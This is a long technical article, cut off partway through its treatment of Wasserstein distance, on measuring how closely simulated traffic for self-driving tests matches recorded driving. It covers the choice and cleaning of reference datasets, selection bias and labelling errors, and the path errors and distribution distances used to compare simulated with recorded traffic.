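# Measuring the Realism of Simulated Traffic Against Recorded Driving

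## What realistic simulated traffic means and why it is measured

Simulated traffic is a computer model of the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around a self-driving vehicle. Developers use it to test driving software before and alongside trials on public roads, because a simulator can repeat one encounter thousands of times without injuring anyone. The vehicle under test is called the ego vehicle, and a simulated road user whose behaviour comes from a model or a set of rules is called a sim agent. Test results apply to real roads only to the extent that sim agents behave like real road users. Engineers check this against naturalistic driving data, which are recordings of ordinary road users in real traffic who were not following a test script.

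Companies now do this on a large scale. Baidu, whose robotaxi fleet had driven more than 390 million kilometres autonomously by October 2026, describes in *Apollo World* (2026) a simulator for developing, training and evaluating driving systems. Its tests range from single encounters to whole virtual taxi trips. When the same sim agents are used for both training and evaluation, the driving software adapts to errors in their behaviour, and the evaluation cannot expose those errors.

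### One cut-in under replay and under rules

Suppose a recording shows a car moving from the next lane into the gap ahead of the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle's human driver eased off the accelerator, the gap reopened, and both cars drove on. A developer wants to know how new software would handle the same few seconds. The simulator places every road user at its recorded starting point and gives the software control of the ego vehicle.

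The simplest way to move the other cars in a simulation is log replay, in which they repeat their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does. This is as faithful as possible if the software drives exactly as the human did, but it can cause unrealistic collisions if the software drives differently. Suppose the software drives 2 metres per second faster. After three seconds it is 6 metres further on, alongside a car that the human was behind, and when that car moves over as recorded, it hits the ego vehicle's side. If the software instead brakes harder than the human did, the replayed car behind runs into its rear. Most real drivers would have waited in the first case and slowed in the second. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) wrote in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, the paper behind a public benchmark for sim agents (WOSAC), that replayed road users "heavily overestimate the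 aggressiveness of real actors".

In *SimNet* (2021), an early learned traffic simulator, the same planner (the part of the software that chooses the vehicle's path) had 60 rear collisions under log replay and 2 among reactive simulated agents. Replay also hid a real fault in the planner, which tended to sit still when it should have set off, for instance at a green light. The count of such cases rose from 32 under replay to 124 when the surrounding traffic reacted. This increase of 92 is larger than the 60 rear collisions under replay, so relabeled collisions can't account for all of it.

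Newer work finds the same thing. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested planners that drive directly from sensor data. Under log replay, between 39 and 47 per cent of episodes ended in a collision, mostly with a replayed car hitting the ego vehicle from behind. Over 656 paired episodes, reactive traffic cut those rear-end hits from 195 to 9. In *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), log replay produced a collision with the ego vehicle in 83.46 per cent of 2,636 scenarios. That figure is closer to a worst case than to a typical rate, because the benchmark uses ego paths chosen to conflict with the recorded traffic.

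The alternative is closed-loop simulation, in which road users react at each step to what the others have done. (Usage varies. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the widely used nuPlan benchmark, also speaks of closed-loop runs when the ego vehicle drives freely among replayed cars.) The traditional sim agent for this job follows the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, a car-following rule from 2000:

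acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver would like, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, s\* the gap the driver wants and a the maximum acceleration. The formula includes no other vehicle but the one directly ahead, so an IDM car doesn't respond to a neighbour edging across the lane line until that neighbour becomes the vehicle ahead, and then it responds all at once. For example, suppose a car is travelling at its desired speed of 15 metres per second when another car at the same speed cuts in, leaving a gap of 8 metres. With typical settings, a is 1 metre per second squared and the wanted gap is 2 metres plus 1.5 seconds of travel, or 24.5 metres. The formula then gives braking of about 9.4 metres per second squared, which is an emergency stop. A human would more likely lift off the accelerator and let the gap grow.

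Simulators differ in what they add to the rule. In *Waymax* (2023), an IDM agent follows its recorded path and changes only its speed, so the recorded cut-in still takes place. nuPlan's IDM cars follow the centre of their lane. According to *nuPlan-R* (2025), they can't reproduce sideways manoeuvres, which removes the cut-in from the test. nuPlan also replays the recorded movements of pedestrians and cyclists, on the grounds that their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model.

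IDM traffic is usually too accommodating to the ego vehicle. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov et al., 2025) re-ran more than a dozen nuPlan planners among sim agents from SMART, a model that learned to drive from recordings and did well in WOSAC. Nearly all the scores fell, with imitation-trained planners losing about 5 points out of 100 on the standard test set, because the IDM cars had been leaving large gaps and yielding early. In lane changes and turns, however, some scores held steady or rose, because SMART cars take account of vehicles in adjacent lanes, while IDM cars ignore them even when one is cutting in.

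Simulated traffic can be learned and reactive without being realistic, as one comparison suggests. When the recorded human drive is scored as if it were a planner on nuPlan's hard test set, it gets about 69 among IDM agents in both *nuPlan-R* and the paper by Hagedorn and colleagues. The score rises to 86 among the learned sim agents of *nuPlan-R*, but Hagedorn and colleagues found that it drops to 64 among SMART agents. Both traffic models learned from recordings and both react, yet they move the same human's score in opposite directions. Some of a drop may be fair, since a replayed human can't respond when a sim agent does something different but plausible. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a planner built on SMART scored 36.76 among SMART agents and 9.96 among sim agents with a cautious style. Because scores vary this much with the choice of sim agents, it is necessary to measure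 which traffic is closer to real traffic.

### Realism as a match between distributions

"Realistic" has no agreed meaning for simulated traffic. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) lists several candidates: matching the statistics of real traffic, reacting plausibly to whatever the ego vehicle does, and reproducing either the logged data or the mental processes behind human driving. A simulator that does well on one of these can do badly on another.

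Most of the measurement literature builds on the statistical meaning. Let x be a starting situation, which includes the road and everyone's movements over the last second or so, and let y be what happens next. Real traffic has some distribution p(y | x) over the possible continuations. A simulator has its own distribution q(y | x), and each rollout is one simulated continuation drawn from it. The simulator has distributional realism when q matches p. For example, if three in ten drivers would cut in at a given gap and speed, about three in ten rollouts should contain the cut-in, with the same spread of timings and distances.

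Under this definition, realistic traffic includes bad driving. A sim agent that never crashes is easy to build, since it can just stay parked. Montali and colleagues warn that designers who filter out all collisions are removing the tail of the distribution, because distracted drivers do exist. Realistic traffic must also be as varied as real driving, and no more so. *Flow-ERD* (2026) treats diversity as a second requirement beside realism, but the distributional definition already includes it, because a simulator that always plays out the most common behaviour is wrong about how often the others occur.

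Simulated traffic should also match real traffic situation by situation, not only in total. Suppose real drivers cut in 30 times in 100 scenes with a long gap, and twice in 100 scenes with a short gap. A simulator that produces 2 cut-ins in the long-gap scenes and 30 in the short-gap scenes matches the total of 32, even though its traffic is far more dangerous.

### One recorded future, many simulated ones

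This definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe p(y | x). A simulator can run the same start a thousand times, but on the street it happened only once. *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* (2026) notes that "each recording is a single realization of the world", and does part of its testing against an older rule-based simulator because that kind of ground truth can be replayed. *Apollo World* gives the example of an unprotected left turn, where the oncoming car may continue or slow down, a pedestrian may step out, and the ego vehicle may wait or go. The log contains only one of these combinations.

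So a rollout that differs from the recording isn't necessarily wrong, and distance from the recorded path is a poor measure of realism. Montali and colleagues ran one prediction model in two ways, repeating its most likely trajectory 32 times or drawing 32 different trajectories. The repeated version stayed slightly closer to the recorded paths, with an average error of 2.50 metres against 2.59. But the varied version scored higher on their realism measure, 0.472 against 0.425, because that measure is based on how much probability a simulator gives the recorded outcome.

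Scoring a simulator by the probability it gave to what happened solves part of the problem, but only over many scenes. Suppose the true chance of a cut-in is 30 per cent, and one simulator produces it in 30 per cent of rollouts and another in 5 per cent. In a single recording with no cut-in, the second simulator looks better because it gave that outcome a probability of 95 per cent, compared with 70 for the first. Over 100 comparable recordings, 30 of them with a cut-in, the average penalty (the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened) is 0.61 for the first simulator and 0.93 for the second, so the accurate simulator scores better, which no single recording could have shown. The other solution is to pool results across agents. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) scores recorded futures by likelihood and separately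 checks collision, off-road and traffic-rule violation rates over all moving sim agents. Pooling needs fewer assumptions but is open to the swapped-gaps error described above.

Neither approach deals with an ego vehicle that does something the recorded driver didn't do, because there is no recorded future for that case. Rahmani and colleagues call this the causality gap, in which models learn from passive observation but testers use them to predict responses to an intervention. In their assessment, no current training method gives a principled guarantee that those responses are right. Zhang and colleagues found that when SMART controlled every vehicle, including the ego vehicle, an average of 0.0125 sim agents per scenario were at fault in a collision with the ego vehicle. When the ego vehicle instead followed an outside path that departed from the log, the average was 0.1419, about eleven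 times as high. They test whether the reactions are safe, legal and physically possible. This is a reasonable substitute for comparison with a recorded future, but passing the test shows only that a reaction is plausible, not that real drivers react that way at the same frequency.

### Three purposes and what each requires

How much of this matters depends on what the simulator is for. A team developing a driving system in ordinary traffic needs common behaviour at roughly the right frequency, and sensible reactions to the ego vehicle. For the cut-in, that means the usual gaps and warning signs, and a driver who sometimes gives up. Leaving out a one-in-a-million manoeuvre would do this team little harm, but traffic that always yields would do a lot, because the planner will learn to push in.

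Estimating a crash rate is much more demanding. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines the failure probability as the expected share of failures when the disturbances around the system follow a probability model p. Any error in p carries over directly into the estimate. If one real cut-in in 10,000 is so tight that the car under test crashes, and the simulator produces one in 5,000, the estimated crash rate from cut-ins is twice the real one, while the average gap over all cut-ins hardly changes. Importance sampling, which draws rare events more often than they occur and then reweights the results, saves computing time but doesn't correct errors in p.

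Corso and colleagues define falsification, the search for failures, as finding any sequence of disturbances that makes the system violate its safety requirement. *Adversarial and Reactive Traffic Entities for Behavior-Realistic Driving Simulation* (2024) separates adversarial traffic, built to provoke safety-critical interactions, from reactive traffic, built to respond as humans would. Because falsification doesn't involve probabilities, adversarial traffic may cut in far more often than real drivers do. Each cut-in must still be one a person could make. A car that jumps sideways from a metre away would hit any driver, so the collision would not be evidence about the software. Searching for the most likely failure does require p, at least accurately enough to rank one failure against another.

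### Behaviour, images and physics

Traffic realism concerns how road users move, which is separate from whether camera images look real. Many simulators, including nuPlan, work at the object level, passing positions, speeds and headings straight to the planner without rendering images. Sensor-level simulators also render camera or lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser light), usually on top of an object-level simulation.

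A simulator's images and its traffic behaviour can fail independently, so sharp images don't show whether the traffic behaves realistically. Li and colleagues ran an existing driving system's object detector on real images and on their own reconstructions of the same scenes. Its detection score was 0.380 on the real images, 0.265 on the reconstructions and 0.242 when the viewpoint moved 3 metres off the recorded path. A planner might crash in such a simulator because the detector missed a car that cut in, so they flag each moment when the rendering can no longer be trusted. They also state that they haven't tested how well their reactive traffic matches real driving.

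Vehicle physics, meaning tyres, suspension and the response to the steering wheel, is a third matter. WOSAC imposes no motion model and treats road users as moving boxes. Physics and behaviour still overlap somewhat, because impossible physics shows up as strange behaviour. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, SMART's rate of infeasible accelerations was 9.74 per cent, against 0.16 per cent for log replay. Comparing accelerations will catch that, but it won't show whether the ego vehicle's simulated brakes work like real ones.

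### The order of work

The checks build on each other, so their order matters. Choosing the reference recordings comes first because they determine what counts as normal, and a simulator that matches motorway driving in one country may be quite wrong for a city in another. The next check covers ordinary behaviour, such as speeds, gaps, lane changes and yielding. Recordings contain plenty of it, so a mismatch is easy to find, and a simulator that gets everyday gaps wrong is unlikely to get dangerously short ones right. Crashes and near-misses then need a separate comparison because they are too rare to affect the averages. The search for failures comes last because a search algorithm concentrates on the situations where failures are easiest to find, and in an unchecked simulator those may well be the situations where the traffic is least realistic.

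## Choosing and checking the recorded traffic used as the reference

A realism score is usually a distance between simulated traffic and a set of recordings, so anything unusual about the recordings affects the score. Recordings of ordinary driving come from instrumented cars, drones, and the sensor-covered cars that self-driving companies operate. Police records add crashes but leave out the driving in between.

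### The main sources

Instrumented cars are ordinary vehicles that carry measuring equipment on their daily trips. In the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, about 3,000 vehicles in Ann Arbor, Michigan, transmitted their speed, position and direction ten times a second, starting in August 2012. According to a US Department of Transportation fact sheet, 2,450 of them had only a "vehicle awareness device", which broadcasts the car's own movements and measures nothing around it. Measuring the gap to the car ahead takes radar or a camera. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021), who built a motorway simulator partly from these recordings in *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, counted 98 vehicles with a suitable system. Data from instrumented cars follow the same vehicle through whole trips, which no other source does. But the drivers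 know about the equipment, and the public Safety Pilot release covers only two months, with the start and end of each trip missing because the department removed them for privacy.

For *The highD Dataset* (2018), Krajewski, Bock and colleagues filmed German motorways from a drone hovering beside the road. One pixel covers about 10 centimetres, vehicles don't hide one another, and drivers hardly notice the drone. But a vehicle stays in the picture for a median of 13.6 seconds, which is too short to show whether a driver who follows closely always does so. The team flew only in sunny, windless weather between 8 am and 5 pm. Most of the recorded traffic is also fast, a drawback for *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), which draws on highD for tests of automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h. exiD, from the same institute in Aachen, uses drones to record motorway entries and exits, where drivers merge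 and change lanes more often.

Self-driving companies collect more hours, mostly in cities. The main public sets are the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021, *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*), Argoverse 2 (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023, *Argoverse 2*) and nuPlan. In all three, the tracks come from lidar and cameras on a car, so a cyclist behind a lorry can drop out of the record until the lorry moves. Argoverse 2's motion data don't include vehicle dimensions, so anyone calculating a bumper-to-bumper gap has to assume them. nuPlan's software infers the state of traffic lights from the traffic, marking a light green when vehicles cross in the direction it controls. A driver who runs a red light may therefore cause it to be labelled green, which makes nuPlan a poor guide to how often people run red lights.

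| Recordings | Amount | Unbroken stretch | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Pilot | about 3,000 vehicles, 56 million km | whole trips, without their ends in the public data | Ann Arbor, Michigan |
| highD | 16.5 hours, 110,000 vehicles, 45,000 km | median 13.6 seconds per vehicle | six motorway sites near Cologne |
| exiD | over 16 hours, 69,430 road users, 27,300 km | one pass through about 420 m of road | seven German motorway entries and exits |
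| Waymo Open Motion | 574 hours | 20 seconds | six US cities |
| Argoverse 2 (motion data) | 763 hours | 11 seconds | six US cities |
| nuPlan | 1,282 hours | drives along set routes | Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore |
| US police crash records | roughly 6 million crashes a year | none | whole country |

Hours are a poor basis for comparing these sources. The 16.5 hours of highD contain 45,000 kilometres of driving because the drone films every vehicle on the road, while an hour from a sensor car covers only one route and the traffic near it. Published sizes for the same dataset also differ. Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021) announced 1,500 hours in *nuPlan*, 218 more than the later count. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) lists 27,300 kilometres and 16 hours of footage for exiD, while *Energy-based Potential Games for Joint Motion Forecasting and Control* (2023) lists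 19 hours. A realism study should therefore name the release it used.

Police crash records typically give the place, road, weather, vehicles and injuries, along with an officer's account of what happened. They don't include second-by-second movements, near-misses or the many minor collisions that nobody reports. They are still the best check on how often simulated traffic should crash, because the trajectory datasets are far too small. The United States has about one police-reported crash for every 800,000 kilometres driven. At that rate, the expected number of crashes in all of highD is about 0.05.

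### How selection distorts the reference

Most driving is uneventful, and the Waymo and Argoverse 2 datasets deliberately leave much of it out. For Waymo, Ettinger and colleagues searched a collection orders of magnitude larger for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns, close passes and hard accelerations, then published the 20-second segments around them. For Argoverse 2, Wilson and colleagues scored each track for "interestingness", using its type of road user, its motion, the complexity of the map, the surrounding traffic and its relation to the recording car. This selection is sensible for training prediction models, which learn little from cars going straight at constant speed, but it's a problem for anyone measuring how often events happen in ordinary driving.

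Suppose a car changes lanes in 4 of every 100 ordinary segments, and the curators keep all 4 but only one in ten of the other 96. Lane changes now appear in 4 of every 13.6 segments, or 29 per cent. A simulator that matches this dataset perfectly produces lane changes about seven times as often as they occur in ordinary driving. Weighting each segment by the inverse of its probability of selection would correct this, if that probability is known.

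Comparing situation by situation doesn't solve the problem either. In the Waymo data the interaction happens close to the 10-second mark, so the curators chose each segment based on what happened after it began. Among scenes in which a car is travelling beside a suitable gap, those where it then cut in were more likely to enter the dataset than those where it stayed in its lane, so the cut-in rate for that situation is too high.

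nuPlan has a different bias. Its operators drove known routes, for instance between hotels and casinos on the Las Vegas strip, under instructions to drive naturally and safely, and the team excluded night and heavy rain. They drove manually throughout. *Towards learning-based planning* contrasts this with most other datasets, including Waymo's, which mix manual and automated driving. In either case the recording car isn't an ordinary road user, and the safe course is to drop its own track from the reference and keep only the traffic around it.

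Recorded traffic may not be entirely natural. Krajewski and colleagues warn that drivers may behave differently around a car with unusual equipment on the outside, and may mistake roadside sensors for speed cameras. The size of this effect is unclear. For sensor cars, one could measure it by comparing the gaps drivers leave behind them with the gaps a drone films on the same road.

Even without any selection, the mix of vehicles depends on where the traffic was recorded. Wilson and colleagues note that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in wintertime Detroit. *exiD (LevelX)*, part of the documentation for the driving-simulation library Tactics2D, reports that the proportions of cars, vans and lorries differ considerably even among exiD's seven motorway sites, and also vary between recordings at one site.

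### Crashes that probably never happened

Software labels most of these tracks, and it makes mistakes. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse sampled 5,000 scenarios at random from the Waymo training set. On average, 4.2 per cent of the recorded trajectories contained at least one collision and 16.3 per cent left the road. The count covered only the road users that Waymo marks for prediction, whose tracks are less noisy than the rest, so the rates for the full data are probably higher.

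Cornelisse considers the collisions almost certainly labelling errors, because the dataset represents normal driving. A Waymo scene lasts 9.1 seconds, so if the 4.2 per cent collision rate were real, each road user would crash about once every three and a half minutes. More likely, the software counts a collision when two labelled boxes overlap, and in a tight queue a box that is slightly too long will overlap the next one. Ettinger and colleagues used a slower and more accurate labelling system than a car can run while driving, but errors of this size evidently remain.

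The off-road figure of 16.3 per cent is harder to interpret. Many of these events must come from misplaced boxes or road edges, but a driver who turns into an unmapped driveway or puts two wheels on the kerb does leave the mapped road. The figure is therefore neither a rate of human error nor a pure error rate of the labels. Both kinds of noise affect the WOSAC score, and sim agents can score higher by reproducing them.

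### A procedure for preparing the reference

The comparison should start by matching conditions that drivers don't choose: road type, speed limit and traffic density. Of exiD's seven sites, four have no speed limit, two have a limit of 100 km/h and one has a limit of 120 km/h, so only two match a simulated motorway with a 100 km/h limit. An analyst can calculate density, the number of vehicles per kilometre of lane, from the tracks and set the simulation to match.

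Yan and colleagues instead selected recordings by actual driving speed. They kept those between 20 and 40 metres per second, on dry roads in daylight, which left about 8,200 hours from Safety Pilot and an earlier Michigan programme with 108 drivers. This is easy, but unlike selecting by speed limit, it removes traffic jams and the end of any braking that takes a car below 20 metres per second. They also had to restrict the simulated speeds to the same range.

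The next step is to filter the recordings. Yan and colleagues split them wherever the data broke off for more than two seconds or the identity of a surrounding vehicle changed. They then discarded pieces of three seconds or less and tracks whose speed or position oscillated severely. Apparent collisions can be checked by looking at how the vehicles move on contact. After a real impact, at least one should slow or swerve abruptly. If both continue smoothly, the overlap is probably due to wrongly sized bounding boxes. Deleting every track with an apparent collision would be quicker, but it would also remove any real crashes, which are the records a study of rare events most needs. Rules such as the minimum length should apply to the simulated tracks too, or the filter itself will create a difference between the simulated and recorded data.

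The recordings used to test a simulator must also come from different places and times than those used to build it. Random splitting doesn't ensure this. Wilson and colleagues cut 11-second scenarios from 30-second logs and then split the scenarios at random, so two scenarios from one log, with the same drivers in the same traffic, can end up on opposite sides of the split. *Energy-based Potential Games for Joint Motion Forecasting and Control* uses a better method, training a prediction model on some exiD sites and taking all test scenarios from a site not used in training. exiD's files give the site, weekday and starting hour of each recording, so splitting by time is also easy.

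As a last step, the analyst splits the held-out recordings into two halves and calculates the distance between them, using the same measure that will later compare simulated traffic with recorded traffic. This distance is the smallest gap worth interpreting. If the simulated traffic is no further from one half than the other half is, the data can't show that anything is wrong with the simulator.

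highD gives a sense of scale. It contains 5,600 complete lane changes, so each half would have about 2,800. If lane changes happened independently, the two counts would typically differ by about 75, or just under 3 per cent, through chance alone. In fact they cluster, since one slow lorry can cause several, and the real difference will be larger. This is why the split should keep whole recordings together. Six sites also allow ten different divisions into three and three, and the spread of the ten distances shows how much depends on the choice of sites. For a simulator of one particular road, the right baseline is the difference between days on that road. For one that should represent motorways in general, it's the difference between sites. The simulated sample should be as large as one half, because small samples look further apart than large ones.

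Even a good result is hard to interpret without knowing how much two halves of the recorded data differ from each other. Yan and colleagues report a Hellinger distance of 0.147 between their simulated speeds and the recorded ones, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1. That would show a clear error in the simulator if two halves of the Michigan recordings were 0.05 apart, but it would be no evidence of error if they were 0.15 apart.

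A real-to-real comparison doesn't detect errors that both halves share. If 4.2 per cent of the collisions in each half are false, the difference is zero, as it is when a selection rule inflates lane changes equally in both. Only an independent source can expose these errors, but sources can define the same event differently. Yan and colleagues' simulated cars travelled 4.86 kilometres per lane change, 9 per cent more than a published real-world figure of 4.45. highD's totals give one lane change every 8 kilometres, but highD counts only lane changes that begin and end within the picture. If each takes five seconds of the 13.6 that a vehicle is visible, the count misses more than a third of them, and the corrected figure is about 5.1 kilometres. That is still 14 per cent above the published figure, so here the choice between two real sources matters more than the simulator's error.

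### Measuring realism without recorded drivers

Sometimes there is no recorded traffic to use as a reference. *RIFT* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) took a driving model trained on nuPlan, adjusted it by trial and error in the simulator CARLA, and used it to control vehicles that were likely to meet the ego vehicle. There were no human recordings for the CARLA scenes, so *RIFT* used two other standards. The first was the distance between the simulated speeds and a target speed preset in CARLA. The second was a Shapiro-Wilk test of speed and acceleration, which gives a value near 1 when data follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve.

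Neither standard contains information about how people drive. If the target is a single speed, traffic in which every car holds that speed gets a perfect distance of zero, while a recording of real drivers does worse because their speeds vary. The bell curve isn't a good standard either. On exiD's motorways, cars are fastest and lorries much slower, so their combined speeds may not form a single bell, and in a city, cars waiting at red lights add a spike at zero. Yan and colleagues point out more generally that human driving doesn't always follow a normal distribution.

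Chen and colleagues also trained a more aggressive version, with a quarter of the penalty for collisions and twice the reward for speed. Its distance from the target speed fell from 4.46 to 3.89, which counts as more realistic, and its normality values stayed level or rose slightly. But its collisions per kilometre rose from 6.83 to 8.41. Another variant, with a different limit on how far each training step could change the model, had only 2.03 collisions per kilometre but the largest distance from the target speed of the four versions compared, 5.92. The faster traffic may well be closer to human speeds, but a preset target can't show whether it is. Comparing it with the nuPlan recordings behind the original model, on roads matched for type, speed limit and density, could have given a rough answer.

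## Measuring the distance between simulated and recorded driving

Once the reference recordings are ready, the analyst has to choose which features of the traffic to compare and which formula to use to measure the difference. Both choices affect the result. Simulated cars can have realistic speeds but unrealistic gaps between them, and the same error can be negligible under one formula and infinite under another.

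### The features usually compared

| Feature | Calculation | What a mismatch usually means |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | change in position per second | wrong preferred speeds, or too little variety among drivers |
| Acceleration and jerk | change in speed per second, and change in acceleration per second | braking that is too harsh or too smooth |
| Gap | metres from a car's front bumper to the rear bumper ahead | cars following too closely or too far back |
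| Headway | gap divided by the following car's speed | the same, allowing for speed |
| Time to collision | gap divided by the closing speed | too many or too few conflicts |
| Lane-change rate | lane changes per kilometre, or per vehicle per second | passive or restless drivers |
| Flow and density | vehicles passing a point per hour, and vehicles per kilometre of lane | traffic that piles up or drains away |

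Acceleration and jerk need care because each step of differentiation magnifies measurement error. With ten recorded positions a second and an independent error of 1 centimetre in each, the typical error is 0.14 metres per second in speed, 2.4 metres per second squared in acceleration and 45 metres per second cubed in jerk. Rahmani and colleagues give 4 metres per second cubed as a typical limit for passenger comfort, so the jerk error is eleven times that limit. Recordings need smoothing before anyone calculates jerk, and the simulated tracks should go through the same filter.

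Time to collision has a different problem because it is defined only while two vehicles are getting closer. A car 20 metres behind another and 5 metres per second faster has a time to collision of 4 seconds, but if their speeds are equal, there is no value. An analyst can cap the values at, say, 10 seconds, or compare the reciprocal, which falls smoothly to zero as the closing speed falls to zero.

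Density belongs on the list even for tests of a single vehicle because it affects the other features. In *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026), two simulators that can't add new cars in the middle of a scene scored 0.96 for collision realism, while the paper's own simulator, RosettaSim, which can, scored 0.88. The paper attributes the higher scores partly to thinner traffic, because cars that leave the scene aren't replaced and the remaining cars have fewer cars to collide with.

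Conditions also matter when comparing speeds. *Extended Field of View Analysis for VideoGAN-based Trajectory Generation* (2026) compares speeds near red lights and near green lights separately. This is worth copying, because a simulator whose cars stop at green and drive through red could still match the recorded speeds in a single overall distribution. The paper also counts vehicles that appear, vanish, merge or split, which are faults that none of the features in the table would reliably reveal.

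### Path errors

The most familiar comparison doesn't use distributions at all. It measures how far each simulated vehicle is from where the recorded one was at the same moment. The average displacement error is

ADE = (1/T) × Σₜ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖

where yₜ is the recorded position at step t, ŷₜ the simulated position and T the number of steps. The final displacement error uses only the last step. Both come from motion prediction, where the aim is to guess what one particular driver did next.

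This aim is wrong for simulation. Suppose 30 per cent of drivers in a given situation cut in, and a cut-in leaves the car one lane, or 3.5 metres, to the side. A simulator that never produces a cut-in has an expected final error of 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.05 metres. A perfect simulator produces a cut-in 30 per cent of the time, but not always in the same cases as the recorded drivers. Its result differs from the recording in 42 per cent of cases (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), so its expected error is 1.47 metres, which is 40 per cent higher. This is why, in the test by Montali and colleagues, repeating the most likely path gave a slightly lower error than drawing varied ones.

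The usual remedy is to run K rollouts and keep only the closest:

minADE = minₖ (1/T) × Σₜ ‖ŷₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ − yₜ‖

With 32 rollouts, the perfect simulator almost certainly produces both outcomes at least once, so its error from this choice falls to nearly zero. But so does the error of a simulator that cuts in 60 per cent of the time, twice as often as real drivers. The best-of-many error shows whether the recorded outcome is within the simulator's range, but almost nothing about how often the simulator produces it. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) also rejects this measure for prediction, because one "lucky" sample can make a model look better than it is, and averages the error over 20 predictions instead. *ECoSim* (2026) defines both the best-of-many and the average error for its simulated traffic, and a large difference between them at least shows that the rollouts vary.

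The error can also be misleadingly low when there are several road users, because the definition in *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (2022) picks the best path for each one separately. At a merge, this can pair car A's path from a rollout where A goes first with car B's path from a rollout where B goes first. The error is then low even though the two paths would collide. The joint version described by Rahmani and colleagues scores all the road users together.

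Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2023) found, in *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop*, that a traffic model can have a low path error and still drive badly. They started several models from the same motorway recordings and measured the final error after five seconds. The model with the lowest error, 4.50 metres, had learned to copy recorded actions one step at a time, but 22 per cent of its vehicles crashed and 59 per cent left the road. A model that had learned to imitate the recordings over whole simulated runs had an error of 4.98 metres, but only 0.9 per cent of its vehicles crashed and 2.5 per cent left the road.

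Splitting the error into two directions helps explain this. The step-by-step model was closer to the recordings along the road (3.60 metres against 4.75) but further off to the side (1.84 metres, about half a lane, against 0.66). Path errors do reveal gross failures. A third model, rewarded only for avoiding crashes and staying on the road, rarely crashed or left the road but ended up 57 metres from the recorded position because it braked whenever it could.

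Short-term path errors are also a poor guide to how accurately a simulator reproduces traffic over several minutes. *Long-term Microscopic Traffic Simulation with History-Masked Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (Guo, Jing and colleagues, 2023) compared simulators with drone recordings of central Athens. Two learned simulators had almost the same position error over 20 seconds, 20.1 and 20.5 metres, but their errors in road density over 800 seconds were 48.7 and 62.1 vehicles per kilometre. The rule-based simulator SUMO had about twice their position error, at 41.3 metres, but its density error of 52.7 was lower than the second learned simulator's.

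### Distances between distributions

The alternative is to pool all the recorded values of a feature, pool all the simulated values, and compare the two histograms. Let pᵢ be the share of recorded values in bin i and qᵢ the share of simulated values. Suppose headways fall into three bins centred on 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 seconds, with shares of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30 in real traffic and 0.05, 0.65 and 0.30 in simulation. Very short headways then occur half as often in simulation as in real traffic.

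**Total variation** is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| = ½ (0.05 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.05

A total variation distance of 0.05 between simulated and recorded headways means that 5 per cent of the simulated headways are in the wrong bin. The distance runs from 0 to 1 and is easy to explain without the formula, which makes it a good choice for everyday behaviour. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If crashes depended only on headway, the simulated crash probability would be within 0.05 of the real one, but that bound is useless when the real probability is one in a million.

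**Hellinger distance** compares square roots:

H = √(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²) ≈ 0.069

Hellinger distance (H) also runs from 0 to 1. Taking square roots gives more weight to differences in small shares. Here the drop from 0.10 to 0.05 contributes almost nine times as much as the rise from 0.60 to 0.65, though both are changes of 0.05. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) proves that Hellinger distance and total variation bound each other. With the definitions used here, total variation is at least H² and at most about 1.41 × H, so either measure can be used to estimate the other roughly.

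**Kullback-Leibler divergence** is the average, over real cases, of the logarithm of how much the simulator underrates them:

KL(real to simulated) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≈ 0.021 nats

(A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms.) Swapping p and q gives 0.017, so the direction has to be reported. The divergence from real to simulated driving becomes infinite if the simulator never produces something that real drivers do, which makes it useful for detecting missing behaviour, provided the samples are large. The divergence from simulated to real driving becomes infinite if the simulator produces something absent from the recordings.

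**Jensen-Shannon divergence** avoids infinities by comparing both distributions with their average, mᵢ = ½(pᵢ + qᵢ):

JS = ½ KL(p to m) + ½ KL(q to m) ≈ 0.0047 nats

The Jensen-Shannon divergence has a maximum of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence, about 0.069 in the headway example. Either suits a summary that needs a finite, symmetric score. Papers abbreviate both to "JSD". Zhang, Tu and colleagues use the abbreviation for the divergence, while *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* uses it for the distance, applied to speed, turning speed and the distance to the nearest road user. The two differ by a factor of about 15 in the headway example, so anyone comparing results across papers needs to check which one each paper reports.

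**Wasserstein distance** takes account of how far apart the bins are. It is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. For a single feature, it equals the area between the cumulative distributions F, where F(x) is the share of values up to x:

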